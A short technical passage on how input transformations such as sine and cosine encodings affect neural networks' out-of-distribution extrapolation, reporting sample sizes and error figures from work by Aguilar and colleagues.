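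The training data must also cover the new representation, which takes fewer examples when the dimension is low. For functions of d angles, with the exact sine and cosine of each angle as inputs, Aguilar and colleagues needed roughly 4^d examples, or 256 for four angles and about 65,000 for eight. A 10% error in the frequency raised the OOD error from 0.008 to 0.258, compared with 0.554 with no transformation. The ID error was slightly lower than with the correct frequency. Supplying the exact transformation for only some of four interacting angles gave worse results than supplying none.

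A network that has to learn the transformation faces the original problem again, because it can learn only from data in the training range. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on sequences whose labels repeat with a fixed period. Networks given a position code with the correct period had an average error of at most 0.2% on later positions. Other networks had adjustable codes that could represent the same period, but training did not reliably find it.
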